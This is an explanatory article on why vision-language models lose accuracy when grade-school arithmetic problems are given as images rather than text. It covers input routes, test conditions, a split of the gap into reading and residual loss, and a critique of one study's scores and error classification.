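# Why vision-language models score lower on arithmetic problems shown as images than on the same problems given as text

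## How a model receives text and images, and how the gap is measured

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. A user can give it an arithmetic problem by typing the words or by supplying a picture of them. A literate person can read the problem in either form, but some models score much lower when it is shown as a picture. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models grade-school word problems in both forms. One model's accuracy was more than 60 percentage points lower with pictures than with text, while others showed no drop.

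The drop in accuracy is puzzling because the models that show it can usually copy out the words in the picture with few mistakes. There are three possible explanations. A model may misread the picture. It may read the picture correctly but answer immediately, without the written steps it produces for the same problem as text (shortened reasoning). Or it may write out the steps but still reason less well from an image than from text. Each of these would increase the text–image gap, which is accuracy on typed problems minus accuracy on the same problems shown as pictures, in percentage points, so the gap alone can't distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires knowing how text and images enter the model and checking what each test holds constant.

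### Two routes into one language model

A language model computes on vectors, which are lists of numbers, so both text and images must first be converted into vectors. For typed text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and the model looks up a stored vector for each token. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (Qwen team, Alibaba, 2025) gives a list size of about 152,000 tokens for one often-tested family of models, and 3,584 numbers per vector for the version with 7 billion parameters. These vectors go straight into the language model, and the font and letter size on the user's screen don't affect them.

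An image has a longer way in. In Qwen2.5-VL it goes like this:

1. Software resizes the image so that its height and width are multiples of 28 pixels.
2. It cuts the image into square patches, 14 pixels on a side.
3. A vision encoder, a neural network of its own with 32 layers, turns every patch into 1,280 numbers. Most of its layers exchange information only among patches in the same window of 8 by 8; four of them do so across the whole image.
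4. A small network, the merger, strings together the numbers from four neighbouring patches and projects them to one vector of 3,584 numbers, the same length as the vector of a text token.
5. The language model takes in these "visual tokens" alongside the text tokens.

One visual token therefore covers a block of 28 by 28 pixels. *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark for long texts shown as images, gives the number of visual tokens as height × width / (14 × 14 × 4), with the example of an 896 by 896 pixel image that becomes 1,024 tokens. The blocks are not aligned with words, so one block may hold a few small letters, half of a large digit, or only blank margin. An 8 given as text has a ready-made vector, but the encoder has to recover an 8 in an image from its shape, and its output can vary with the digit's font, size and position on the grid.

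*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced the LLaVA model, used an earlier, simpler version of this design. It connected an existing image encoder to an existing language model with a single trained matrix, which converted image features into vectors of the same length as word vectors. Qwen3-VL, the successor to Qwen2.5-VL, still has the three parts (encoder, merger, language model), but according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), features from three depths of the vision encoder also go into the first three layers of the language model. The Qwen team started from a language model already trained on text. They first trained only the merger, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge and OCR data (OCR, optical character recognition, is the copying of text out of an image), then trained all the parts together.

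Some models have no vision encoder. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) describe the encoder as still the usual choice, but they also study models that feed projected image patches directly into the language model, whose early layers then take over the encoder's work. Even these models receive typed words by lookup but words in an image as pixels.

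### Why a picture of text makes a controlled test

A fair comparison of the two routes needs problems with the same content on both. Rendered text nearly meets this requirement. The experimenter draws the problem's words and symbols on a plain background and adds or removes nothing. Sun and colleagues use black letters on a white canvas of 1280 by 720 pixels. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026) also draw black on white in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, and they explain that rendering keeps the problem's meaning fixed and changes only the input route. Missing information therefore cannot explain a drop in accuracy.

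A geometry figure may show a length that the typed question leaves out, and a photograph holds more information than any caption. *Lost in Translation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes tasks by whether they keep their essential information when converted from one form to the other. Word problems do, but questions that use a photograph in place of some of the text often don't.

Even carefully paired problems can differ in more than format. *IsoBench* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) matched function plots, drawn networks, chessboards and science figures with text versions of the same content. One author wrote the descriptions of the science figures by hand, because GPT-4's descriptions often included reasoning and outside knowledge, which inflated the text scores. Some of the pictures also require a skill that the text does not. To say how many pieces a plotted line has, a model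 must find its bends, whereas the formula lists the pieces.

The font, letter size and canvas chosen to render a problem as an image can change a model's score. With formulas, the typed version is usually in LaTeX, a markup code, while the image shows the finished symbols, so the two versions differ in notation as well as in how the model receives them. The comparison is cleanest with plain word problems, where both versions use the same words.

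### One wrong answer, two possible causes

In an invented problem, Tom has 18 stickers, buys 5 more and gives 3 to his sister. How many does he have now? The right answer is 20. If a model shown the problem as a picture answers 15, it may have misread the 3 as an 8 and computed 18 + 5 − 8 = 15. Or it may have read every digit correctly but left out the purchase and computed 18 − 3 = 15.

The misread digit is a reading failure, meaning the answer is wrong because the model misread the words or numbers in the picture. In a reasoning failure, such as the forgotten purchase, the model reads the problem correctly but still gets the wrong answer. An accuracy score counts both simply as wrong answers. Written working would usually show which failure occurred, since "18 + 5 − 8" reveals the misread digit, but a reply of just "15" does not. Shortened reasoning can therefore cause an error and also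 remove the evidence of what the error was.

### The test conditions

Experimenters therefore add conditions in which the model has to copy the text out. Sun and colleagues ran five conditions side by side:

| Condition | What the model gets as a picture | What it gets as typed text |
|---|---|---|
| Text mode | Nothing | Problem and instruction |
| Image mode, instruction inside the picture | Problem and instruction | Nothing |
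| Image mode, typed instruction | Problem | Instruction |
| One-pass transcription | Problem | Instruction to copy out the text and then solve, in one reply |
| Transcribe-then-solve | Problem, in the first pass only | First pass: instruction to copy. Second pass: the model's own copy, as an ordinary text problem |

The instruction may itself affect scores. For GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic word problems with 1,319 in its test set, it tells the model to put only the final answer between two tags. This could lead a model to skip the working, and to do so more readily in one condition than in another. Studies also differ in where they put the instruction, so an image-mode score is hard to interpret without knowing which row of the table it belongs with. Lau and colleagues type an instruction to reason in every condition, so their image scores belong with the third row.

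Transcribe-then-solve separates reading from solving most clearly. In the first pass, the model sees the image and is told to copy every number and symbol as shown, preserve line breaks where possible and mark unclear words as illegible, without interpreting or summarising. In the second pass, it solves the problem from the transcript without the image. One-pass transcription keeps the image available and asks the model to transcribe and solve in a single reply, so Sun and colleagues raised the reply limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. This method tests whether a reminder to read first is enough, but not how the model would perform with the text alone.

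### Splitting the gap into two losses

With three accuracy scores in hand (text mode, image mode and transcribe-then-solve), Lau and colleagues split the gap by simple algebra:

text − image = (text − transcribed) + (transcribed − image)

Reading loss is the text score minus the transcribed score, the accuracy lost when the model works from its own transcript instead of the original text. Residual loss is the transcribed score minus the image score, the further accuracy lost when the model works from the image instead of its transcript. Suppose a model solves 90 percent of the problems from text, 88 percent from its own transcripts and 60 percent from images. The gap is 30 points, of which 90 − 88 = 2 are reading loss and 88 − 60 = 28 are residual loss, so poor transcription explains very little of this model's gap.

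The equation holds for any three numbers because the transcribed score cancels out, so the causes of the losses have to be established separately. A reading loss can come from misread digits, but Lau and colleagues point out that formatting changes in the copy can also produce one. The residual loss includes answers that went wrong because the model skipped its working and answers that went wrong despite full working. Only a further experiment, such as telling the model to reason step by step, can distinguish the two. The residual loss may also include some misreading, since a model that reads accurately when its only task is to copy might read less accurately when its task is to answer, and the transcript from the copying pass would not show this.

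Both losses are sometimes negative in real data. A faithful copy contains nothing that the original lacks, so a negative reading loss points to something other than reading. In tests by Sun and colleagues, Pixtral-12B solved 4 percent of GSM8K from typed text and 55 percent from its own transcripts, most likely because of the way it responded to the original prompt. Lau and colleagues found a far smaller advantage for transcripts in some of their tests on competition mathematics. A negative residual loss means that the model did better from the picture than from its own transcript. This can happen when the model copies badly or when the transcript drops useful layout, such as the indentation in computer code. The two losses can also cancel, in which case the gap alone doesn't reveal them. GPT-5.2 had almost no text–image gap on GSM8K, yet its score from transcripts was about 28 points below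 its scores from text and from images.

Small negative losses, such as minus one point, may be due to chance. At 90 percent accuracy on 1,319 problems, the standard error of a single score is about 0.8 points.

Averages over a whole benchmark also don't track individual problems. A reading loss of 2 points could mean that the model got 2 more problems in 100 wrong, or that it got 10 more wrong and 8 others right. *VLMs Read Aloud* (Shi, 2026), which tests question answering on passages shown as images, addresses this by sorting the questions first. It counts a question as recognised if the correct answer appears word for word in the model's own transcript of the image. The "read–use gap" is the model's accuracy on recognised questions when it answers from its transcript, minus its accuracy on the same questions when it answers from the image. With letters 15 pixels tall, Qwen3-VL-8B recognised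 84 percent of the questions. It answered 66.4 percent of these correctly from its transcript and 55.7 percent from the image, a gap of 10.7 points (95 percent interval 4.7 to 16.6). On a subset of 90 questions, GPT-6.1 had a gap of 3.6 points and Gemini 4 had none.

This measures failure after successful reading more strictly than the residual loss, which also averages over misread problems. It does not carry over directly to arithmetic, because the answer to a word problem is not written in the picture. For these problems, the experimenter has to compare the whole transcript with the original, since even one miscopied digit can lead to a wrong answer.

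### Another quantity with the same name

Many papers, including that of Sun and colleagues, call the text–image gap a "modality gap". In an older sense, used by Liang, Zhang and colleagues in *Mind the Gap* (2022), the phrase means a distance between vectors in embedding models such as OpenAI's CLIP, which turn an image and a caption into one vector each so that a program can compare them. Liang and colleagues measured the distance between the average vector of 5,000 images and the average vector of their captions. In CLIP, where every vector has length 1, this distance was 0.82. Researchers still use the phrase in this sense, for instance in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026). The distance does not measure how well a model solves problems, and a larger distance does not necessarily mean a worse model. Liang and colleagues found that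 increasing it could improve CLIP's performance on some classification tasks.

### History: the forerunners of 2023 and 2024

The comparison on GSM8K goes back to October 2023, when Zhang and colleagues reported that GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images, solved 96 percent of the problems as text and 54 percent as images. The two versions of a problem were both right or both wrong 58 percent of the time. That is the most those two scores allow, so GPT-4V also solved as text every problem it solved as an image. To rule out misreading, they had the model copy equations from images, which it did correctly 87 percent of the time, and they attributed the gap to reasoning. But accuracy on the equations fell from 80 percent as text to 58 percent as images, and the 13 percent of failed copies could explain more than half of that fall. The evidence for their explanation is stronger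 on word problems, where a two-step prompt (describe the image in words, then answer using both the description and the image) raised image accuracy to 96 percent. In April 2024 Fu and colleagues found that models scored higher on text than on images across 1,887 problems, by 28.7 points for Claude 3 Opus, 18.7 for GPT-4 Turbo and 14.9 for Gemini Pro. Their images were plots, boards and figures, so these gaps include the difficulty of seeing what the images show. They also noticed that answers to images were cursory and sometimes skipped the reasoning that the prompt had asked for. *PixelWorld* (2025) tested text rendered as images and found scores about the same as for plain text on understanding sentences and paragraphs, but lower on mathematics, logic and program repair. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning narrowed that difference without closing it.

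## Grade-school arithmetic: seven models tested in text and image mode

GSM8K produced both the largest text–image gaps and some of the smallest in the experiments that Sun and colleagues first posted in March 2026 and revised in May. A typical problem describes a dance class of 20 students, in which 20 percent take contemporary dance, 25 percent of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. The task is to find the percentage of the class that takes hip-hop. Each step is easy. Four students take contemporary, which leaves 16. Four of those take jazz, so 12 of the 20 take hip-hop, or 60 percent. But GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, and a model that writes none of them down has to produce the answer directly.

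### How the test ran

Six of the seven models have downloadable weights. Three come from Alibaba: the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. InternVL3-8B and its successor, InternVL3.5-8B, come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Pixtral-12B comes from the French company Mistral. The seventh model is the December 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each model received all 1,319 test problems, with no worked examples in the prompt. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, was 0.1, so a second run would probably give much the same replies. Replies could run to 1,024 tokens, which is ample for grade-school arithmetic, since Qwen3-VL-8B's text-mode replies averaged 618 characters. The images were 1280 by 720, with text in Noto Sans Math, a plain printed typeface.

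The format instruction about the two answer tags allowed working outside the tags, but the prompt never asked for it. All scores are percentages of problems solved:

| Model | Text mode | Image mode, instruction inside the picture | Image mode, typed instruction | One-pass transcription | Transcribe-then-solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.83 | 96.51 | 85.14 | 77.86 | 68.16 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.01 | 42.53 | 49.51 | 0.00 | 87.87 |
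| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.30 | 95.30 | 95.22 | 87.64 | 94.47 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.79 | 8.11 | 4.93 | 0.00 | 55.12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.48 | 24.79 | 20.24 | 18.50 | 20.17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.07 | 94.92 | 4.47 | 0.00 | 96.13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.56 | 30.71 | 39.58 | 17.97 | 94.77 |

The first two columns give the cleanest comparison because the wording is identical and the only difference is whether the model receives it as text or as an image. Qwen3-VL-8B falls by 62.85 points, from 1,234 problems solved in text to 405 in images, and InternVL3-8B falls by 35.48 points. No other model drops noticeably. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solves two fewer problems from images than from text, InternVL3.5-8B solves the same number, and GPT-5.2 solves nine more. With 1,319 problems, the standard error of a score is at most 1.4 points, so chance can explain these small differences but not the two large drops.

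Sun and colleagues write that drops on GSM8K exceed 60 points "for several models". In the second column, only one model drops that much. Qwen2.5-VL-32B also does in the typed-instruction column, where it loses 90.60 points, and InternVL3-8B passes 60 only under one-pass transcription. The table does not show that most models lose most of their arithmetic accuracy when problems are shown as images.

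The gap also doesn't consistently shrink in newer models. In their discussion of limitations, Sun and colleagues cite InternVL3.5-8B as a sign that newer models have smaller gaps, and the gap does disappear between the older and newer InternVL versions. But the older Qwen2.5-VL-32B has no gap when the whole problem is shown in the image, while the newer Qwen3-VL-8B has the largest gap of all. The older Qwen model is four times the size of the newer one, and size may matter more than age, but one pair of models can't separate the two effects.

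*Investigating the effect of Input Modality on Reasoning in VLMs* (2026), a student project at the University of South Florida, tested two older models on 100 GSM8K problems. Qwen2-VL-2B scored 55 percent on the problems as text and 30 percent on them as images, and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B scored 40 percent and 21 percent. With only 100 problems, each score has a standard error of four to five points, so the drops of 25 and 19 points are very probably real, but each could be about 13 points larger or smaller.

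### Where the instruction stands

Qwen2.5-VL-32B solves 94.92 percent of the problems when the image contains both the problem and the instruction, but only 4.47 percent when the image contains only the problem and the instruction is typed. It gets at least 1,193 problems right in the first condition and wrong in the second, and falls from among the best of the seven models to the worst, behind Pixtral-12B. The reported gap between its text and image scores would therefore be 91 points if only the typed-instruction condition were tested, and none if only the other were.

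A score below 5 percent suggests that the scoring program could not use the model's replies, or that the model replied to something other than the question. Misreading can't explain the score, because the problem looks the same in both conditions and the model solves nearly all of the test in one of them. Shortened reasoning could explain part of it, if the typed instruction made the model answer at once. But Qwen3-VL-8B still solved 31 percent with image-mode replies that averaged only 32 characters, and it would be odd for a model four times larger to do so much worse by taking the same shortcut.

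The wording of the typed prompt gives some support to the second suspicion. The prompt first tells the model to follow the instruction in the image, then repeats the format instruction about the tags. But Sun and colleagues had removed the format instruction from the image for this condition, leaving only a word problem, with no instruction except the question at its end. *PixelWorld* had used almost the same opening sentence, but its images did contain the instruction. The mismatch may have caused Qwen2.5-VL-32B's poor result, but this is a guess, since nobody has run the condition with a more natural sentence, such as a request to solve the problem shown. If it did, it affects only some tasks, because with the same typed sentences the model scored 91.30 percent on ARC, a multiple-choice test of school science, slightly more than the 90.02 percent it scored with everything in the image.

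The effect varies among the other models. GPT-5.2 loses 11 points when the instruction moves from the picture to typed text, while Qwen3-VL-8B gains 9 and InternVL3-8B gains 7. InternVL3.5-8B's score doesn't change. In earlier tests on tables, *PixelWorld* often found worse results with a typed question beside a picture of a table than with an all-text or all-picture version. It suggests that splitting a task between text and image makes it harder. That may be true for GPT-5.2, but it can't be a general rule if two of the seven models do better with the split.

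In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) provide independent evidence that small changes in wording matter in this setting. They gave models a picture of one GSM8K problem together with the typed text of another, made either the picture or the text progressively harder to read, and measured how far the model's preference shifted toward the undamaged source. One version of the prompt presented the text as the problem and the picture as an attachment, and another called them Source A and Source B. With the first wording, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's preference shifted more when the text was damaged than when the picture was, by 0.81 on a scale comparing the log-probabilities of the two answers. With the neutral wording, the difference shrank to 0.06. The change in wording had a statistically significant effect on four of the five models compared, though not all in the same direction.

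### Two text scores that are too low

Pixtral-12B solved 50 of the 1,319 problems as typed text, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 257. Difficulty reading images can't explain these low scores, because the models received only text. If the text scores are unreliable, the gap between text and image scores means little.

The scores are far out of line with what other groups report for models of this size. *GSM8K-V* (Yuan, Yan and colleagues, 2025) redrew the GSM8K problems as sequences of illustrated scenes and, for comparison, also ran 34 vision-language models on the original text. Of these, 27 scored above 90 percent. Ovis2.5-2B, with about 2 billion parameters, scored 86.28, and the lowest score in the main comparison was 75.51, from MiniCPM-V-4.6. InternVL3.5-8B appears in both studies, scoring 95.30 in one and 90.67 in the other. A gap of 60 or 70 points is therefore well beyond the ordinary difference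 of about 5 points between laboratories.

The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* gives 95.3 percent for the 72-billion-parameter version of the same family. For text-only models closer in size to the 7B version, the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) lists scores, obtained with written working, of 85.7 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, 76.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 64.1 for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. If 19.48 accurately reflected its ability, Qwen2.5-VL-7B would be less than a third as good at school arithmetic as Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an older text model with about a fifth of its parameters.

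Pixtral's own results contradict its text score more directly. It scored 55.12 percent when working from its own transcripts, so it could do the arithmetic in at least 727 problems, but in text mode it got credit for 50. Both models also did well on ARC in text mode, where Pixtral-12B scored 84.64 percent and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 87.20 percent.

One possible cause is that the models answered too tersely, taking "only the final answer" as a request for a bare number. Pixtral's replies in text mode averaged 115 characters, less than a fifth of the length of Qwen3-VL-8B's. Terse replies do a lot of harm on a five-step problem but little on ARC, where the answer is one letter and many questions need only a remembered fact.

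The other possible cause is answer extraction, in which a program looks for the final answer in the reply and compares it with the right one. Sun and colleagues say that for GSM8K they take the answer from the chain of reasoning, but they don't give the exact rule, such as how they treat a reply without tags. Their error types include replies with the right answer in the wrong format, such as missing tags. Some right answers across their benchmarks were therefore counted as wrong, but it is unclear how many came from Pixtral-12B or Qwen2.5-VL-7B on arithmetic.

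Other evaluators have had the same problem and handled it in different ways. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) chose a version of GSM8K for its better answer-extraction rules and applied both strict and flexible extraction. Ghosh and colleagues asked for step-by-step work and a final answer after a fixed marker. If the marker was missing, their program took the last number in the reply. In *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model scored low when the prompt asked it to first identify the relevant values in a chart. The paper attributes this largely to the model's failure to follow the instruction rather than an inability to solve the questions. Its scoring program accepted a labelled answer field or a bare one-line answer, and rejected replies with extra explanation.

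Of the two causes, terseness has somewhat more support for Pixtral-12B because its reply length was measured. But the two can easily occur together, and there is less evidence for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its five scores range only from 18.50 to 24.79, and it doesn't benefit from its own transcripts as Pixtral does. Its scores could be this similar because the model always answers immediately, or because the extraction program misses the answer in the same large share of replies every time. Rescoring the saved replies with a more lenient rule would distinguish these explanations. The extraction was at fault if the right number appears near the end of most of the failed replies; otherwise, the model was getting the problems wrong.

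Sun and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-VL-7B as strongly robust to the change from text to pictures, partly because it often scores higher on pictures. On GSM8K, it scores 5.31 points higher on pictures, and Pixtral-12B scores 4.32 points higher. Both gains are too large for chance, but the underlying scores don't measure arithmetic, so they don't support that description. The gap for these two models on GSM8K is better treated as unknown than as absent.

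### Reading loss and residual loss

For Qwen3-VL-8B the doubts about scoring are much weaker. Its scores of 93.56 from text and 94.77 from transcripts are where one would expect them for a model of its size, so the prompt and the extraction rule evidently work on its typed input. Splitting its gap gives

93.56 − 30.71 = (93.56 − 94.77) + (94.77 − 30.71)

or 62.85 = −1.21 + 64.06. The reading loss is slightly negative, at 16 problems in the transcripts' favour, which chance can easily produce. The whole of the gap is residual loss. This holds for single problems and not just on average, because the model solved 1,250 problems from its transcripts and 405 from the pictures. Even if every one of the 405 is also among the 1,250, there remain 845 problems that the model copied out well enough to solve and then failed to solve when it had the picture in front of it. Using the typed-instruction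 score of 39.58 instead changes little, since the residual loss is then still 55.19 points.

The same split for all seven models, with the instruction inside the picture:

| Model | Text–image gap | Reading loss | Residual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.85 | −1.21 | 64.06 |
| InternVL3-8B | 35.48 | −9.86 | 45.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.15 | −1.06 | 1.21 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.00 | 0.83 | −0.83 |
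| GPT-5.2 | −0.68 | 27.67 | −28.35 |
| Pixtral-12B | −4.32 | −51.33 | 47.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −5.31 | −0.69 | −4.62 |

InternVL3-8B resembles Qwen3-VL-8B, but it scores almost 10 points higher from its own transcripts than from the original text, far more than chance would explain. The text-mode prompt must therefore have lowered its score, as it did with Pixtral-12B, though by less. The second query may have been worded differently, or the layout of the transcript may have prompted the model to write out more of its working. In either case, its text score of 78.01 understates what it can do. The 35-point gap therefore understates how much it loses when problems are shown as images, and the residual loss of 45 points is the better measure.

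By this calculation, Pixtral-12B has a residual loss of 47 points, even though it appears to do slightly better with images. This figure is less reliable because the scoring of the model's image replies is as doubtful as the scoring of its text replies. It still shows how a text score that is too low can hide a large loss.

GPT-5.2 is the only model with a large positive reading loss, but the label is misleading here. The model solves 96.51 percent of the problems directly from images, so it can read them. Something else must have gone wrong between its transcript and its final answer, and Sun and colleagues offer no explanation. On ARC, the same two-pass procedure did not lower GPT-5.2's score, which was 97.18 percent from its transcripts and 96.25 percent from the original text.

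The split doesn't explain why the residual loss is so large for Qwen3-VL-8B. The model's short replies suggest that it skipped intermediate steps, and retraining it on its own written solutions later closed nearly all of the gap. Neither fact rules out that the model also reasons somewhat worse from images when it does write out the steps. The GSM8K scores alone don't test this, because the model was never prompted to write them out.

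### One prompt for copying and solving

Nearly every model did worse when asked to copy the problem from the image and solve it in a single reply. InternVL3-8B, Pixtral-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 0.00 percent, although they solved 88, 55 and 96 percent of the problems when they copied and solved in separate passes. Qwen3-VL-8B fell to 17.97 percent, lower than when it was asked to solve the problem directly from the image. GPT-5.2 and InternVL3.5-8B kept most of their accuracy, at 77.86 and 87.64 percent, but they had no gap between image and text scores for this method to close.

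Sun and colleagues conclude that current models do not naturally copy and then reason in one pass. This may be right for the lower but non-zero scores, but it is hard to accept for the zeros, because a model that guessed small whole numbers would get a few of the 1,319 answers right by luck. The zeros suggest that the replies contained no answer that the program recognised.

The prompt is a likely reason. For the copying part, Sun and colleagues reused the guidelines from the two-pass test, which tell the model to act as an OCR model and not to interpret what it reads. The single-pass prompt combines these guidelines with an instruction to solve the problem, and a model that follows the guidelines stops once it has copied the problem. The higher limit of 4,096 tokens would not help, because the limit isn't what ends such a reply.

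In 2023, Zhang and colleagues eliminated GPT-4V's gap on GSM8K with a gentler prompt of the same kind, which had the model describe each picture before answering. The model and prompt were both different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the zeros resulted from the wording.

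## What the wrong answers look like: a classification of 4,195 errors

Qwen3-VL-8B failed on at least 845 GSM8K images even though it had copied out their text well enough to solve the problems. Accuracy scores don't show what went wrong in those replies, so Sun and colleagues also sorted 4,195 wrong answers from five benchmarks by type. They concluded that models do worse on images mainly because they stop writing out their reasoning. The two models whose reply lengths they report do give short replies to images. It is much less certain that this causes the gap, because of how the sample and the categories were put together.

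### How the categories arose

Sun and colleagues used grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers derive their categories from the material instead of fixing them beforehand. They began by sampling 1,000 errors evenly across models, benchmarks and input modes. For each error, GPT-5.2 received the question, the right answer and the tested model's raw reply. It then described the failure in a few words and either picked a label from a running list or proposed a new one. This produced 415 labels, too many to be useful for counting.

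In the next phase, GPT-5.2 compared new errors with the list and proposed adding, merging or rewording labels, and a human annotator approved or rejected each proposal. The phase ended after 50 errors in a row needed no new label. A human expert then grouped the remaining labels into a handful of categories, including calculation errors, format errors, failures to recall a fact or concept, reasoning errors, incomplete replies and a miscellaneous category.

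After settling the categories, Sun and colleagues classified up to 150 errors for each pairing of a model with a benchmark, drawn from text mode and both image modes. Besides GSM8K and ARC, the benchmarks were MMLU (14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and HumanEval (which asks for short Python functions). The 33 pairings averaged about 127 errors each. The abstract's figure of over 5,000 examples probably includes the first 1,000.

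### Replies of 32 characters

Qwen3-VL-8B's replies average 618 characters in text mode and 32 in image mode. Pixtral-12B's average drops from 115 to 23. The two tags around the final answer take up 17 characters, so a typical image-mode Pixtral reply with both tags has room for about six more, enough for a number or an option letter but no working. Qwen3-VL-8B has room for about 15, enough for one short sum.

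Sun and colleagues illustrate the habit with a GSM8K problem about a hiker on a 12-mile trail. She walks the first 4 miles in one hour and the next 2 miles in another hour. The task is to find how fast she must walk the rest to average 4 miles per hour over the whole trail. At that average, the trail takes 12 / 4 = 3 hours, so she has one hour left for the remaining 12 − 4 − 2 = 6 miles and must walk at 6 miles per hour. The model answered 6 when given the problem as text and 12 when given it as an image.

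The model may have answered 12 because the problem gives that number as the length of the trail. It may instead have calculated correctly that 6 miles remained but allowed only half an hour for them, since 6 / 0.5 = 12. It may also have misread something. Sun and colleagues argue that writing out the steps would help the model detect and correct such an error, which is plausible for a problem of this length.

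According to the abstract, most of the models gave replies to images that were 8.6 to 85 times shorter than their replies to text. The error analysis gives average lengths only for Qwen3-VL-8B and Pixtral-12B, whose replies were about 19 and 5 times shorter, which puts Pixtral-12B outside the abstract's range. Reply lengths for models without a gap, such as Qwen2.5-VL-32B, would be the most useful. If that model also cut its replies to a few dozen characters, short replies alone could not explain why Qwen3-VL-8B lost so much. If it still wrote out its working, the case for shortened reasoning as the cause would be much stronger.

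Pixtral-12B's GSM8K scores are too low to be believable, so they add little to that case. Its text score on ARC is sound, and there its accuracy fell from 84.64 percent with text to 61.77 percent with images. Many ARC questions need little working, so missing steps may not explain the 23-point drop.

### Models that write more from images

Images shorten reasoning in some models but lengthen it in others. In *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?*, Ge (2026) tested newer models that reason at length before they answer. The main test was QuALITY, a set of 2,086 multiple-choice questions about articles of roughly 5,900 tokens each, which the models received as either text or rendered images. Across QuALITY and a second collection of long documents, the four general-purpose models wrote 1.5 to 3.5 times as many tokens when they read from images as when they read from text.

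The models still lost accuracy. With the larger of two font sizes, Qwen3.8-27B wrote 2.14 times as much from images as from text, and its score fell from 92.65 to 88.22 percent. When asked to transcribe the images, it recovered 98.7 percent of the words. For questions that the model got right from text and wrong from images, Ge also checked whether it had correctly transcribed the sentences that its text-mode reasoning quoted as evidence. It had transcribed 93.3 percent of them nearly completely, compared with 94.8 percent for questions it got right both ways, and chance could explain the difference. Another model, Kimi-K3, returned to its text-mode accuracy and reply length when it worked from its own transcript.

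Among questions answered correctly in both modes, 74 to 86 percent of the additional tokens came before the model had settled on its final answer, so most of the extra writing was not double-checking. Small print was not the whole explanation either, because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still wrote 1.55 times as much on QuALITY when the letters were so large that the images took about as many tokens as the text.

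Ge suggests that the two results may have a common origin. If models have more difficulty using what is in an image, those that reason explicitly may reason at greater length, and those that don't may answer prematurely and less accurately. This is a conjecture, and finding a passage in a long article has little in common with solving a three-line word problem. If the conjecture is right, short replies are partly a symptom of the difficulty with images, and making a model write more would not necessarily remove that difficulty.

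### Shares of errors and numbers of errors

Sun and colleagues base their explanation on how the mix of errors changes between input modes. Calculation errors make up 11.1 percent of errors in text mode and 16.7 percent in image mode, while format errors rise from 5.9 to 8.0 percent. Sun and colleagues argue that written steps help a model calculate correctly and follow format instructions, so these errors should increase when the steps disappear. Because the shares of recall and reasoning errors hardly change, they infer that images leave a model's knowledge and logical ability intact.

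The inference doesn't follow, because these are shares of the errors, not of the problems. Qwen3-VL-8B got 85 GSM8K problems wrong in text mode and 914 wrong in image mode. If reasoning errors were 20 percent of the total in both modes, the model would have made 17 of them from text and 183 from images, nearly eleven times as many. When the share stays the same, the number of reasoning errors does too only if the total number of errors is also unchanged, as it is for InternVL3.5-8B on GSM8K, and then there is no gap between text and image scores to explain.

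The counts behind the percentages can't solve this problem, because each pairing could contribute at most 150 errors to the classification. Over the three input modes, Qwen3-VL-8B made 1,796 errors on GSM8K and 303 on ARC, so the sample contains at most about a twelfth of its arithmetic errors and about half of its science errors.

The limit may also have produced part of the rise in calculation errors. Sun and colleagues report that calculation failures dominate on GSM8K, while recall failures are common on ARC, GPQA and MMLU. If they drew the 150 at random from all the errors of a pairing, Qwen3-VL-8B would have contributed about 7 errors from GSM8K and 48 from ARC in text mode, and about 76 and 52 in image mode. GSM8K would then account for 13 percent of the model's sampled errors on these two benchmarks in text mode and 59 percent in image mode. Theishare of calculation errors would rise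 in image mode even if the model made the same kinds of mistake on each benchmark. Drawing equal numbers from each mode would largely avoid the problem. A breakdown by benchmark and input mode together would too, but the published figures give the two separately.

Separating text results from image results also weakens the connection Sun and colleagues draw between the shortened reasoning and errors in code. On HumanEval, 36.3 percent of the errors were incomplete replies and 24.5 percent were format errors, but these percentages combine both modes, and four of the seven models wrote more correct programs from images than from text.

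Chance is a smaller concern. If the 4,195 errors divide about evenly among the three input modes, the 5.6-point rise in calculation errors is more than four times its standard error. The 2.1-point rise in format errors is less certain, at only about twice its standard error. These concerns cast doubt on the claim that the other kinds of error do not change, but not on the finding that models make more calculation errors from images where accuracy falls steeply.

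### Any wrong number counts as a calculation error

The classification has no category for misreading. Its instructions put every numerical error under "calculation", even when the only mistake in a sum is a misread digit. Under this rule, the hiker's 12 is also a "calculation" error, whether the model misread the problem, lost track of the time left or did no arithmetic at all.

The rule matters more in image mode because the replies are short. When a model leaves out a step in written working, a classifier would call it a reasoning error, but when the reply is only a number, the same mistake looks like a calculation error. This could make the share of calculation errors rise while the share of reasoning errors stays level, the pattern that Sun and colleagues take as evidence that logical ability is unharmed.

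They also checked how consistently annotators could apply the categories, and report a kappa of 0.57 to 0.69. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

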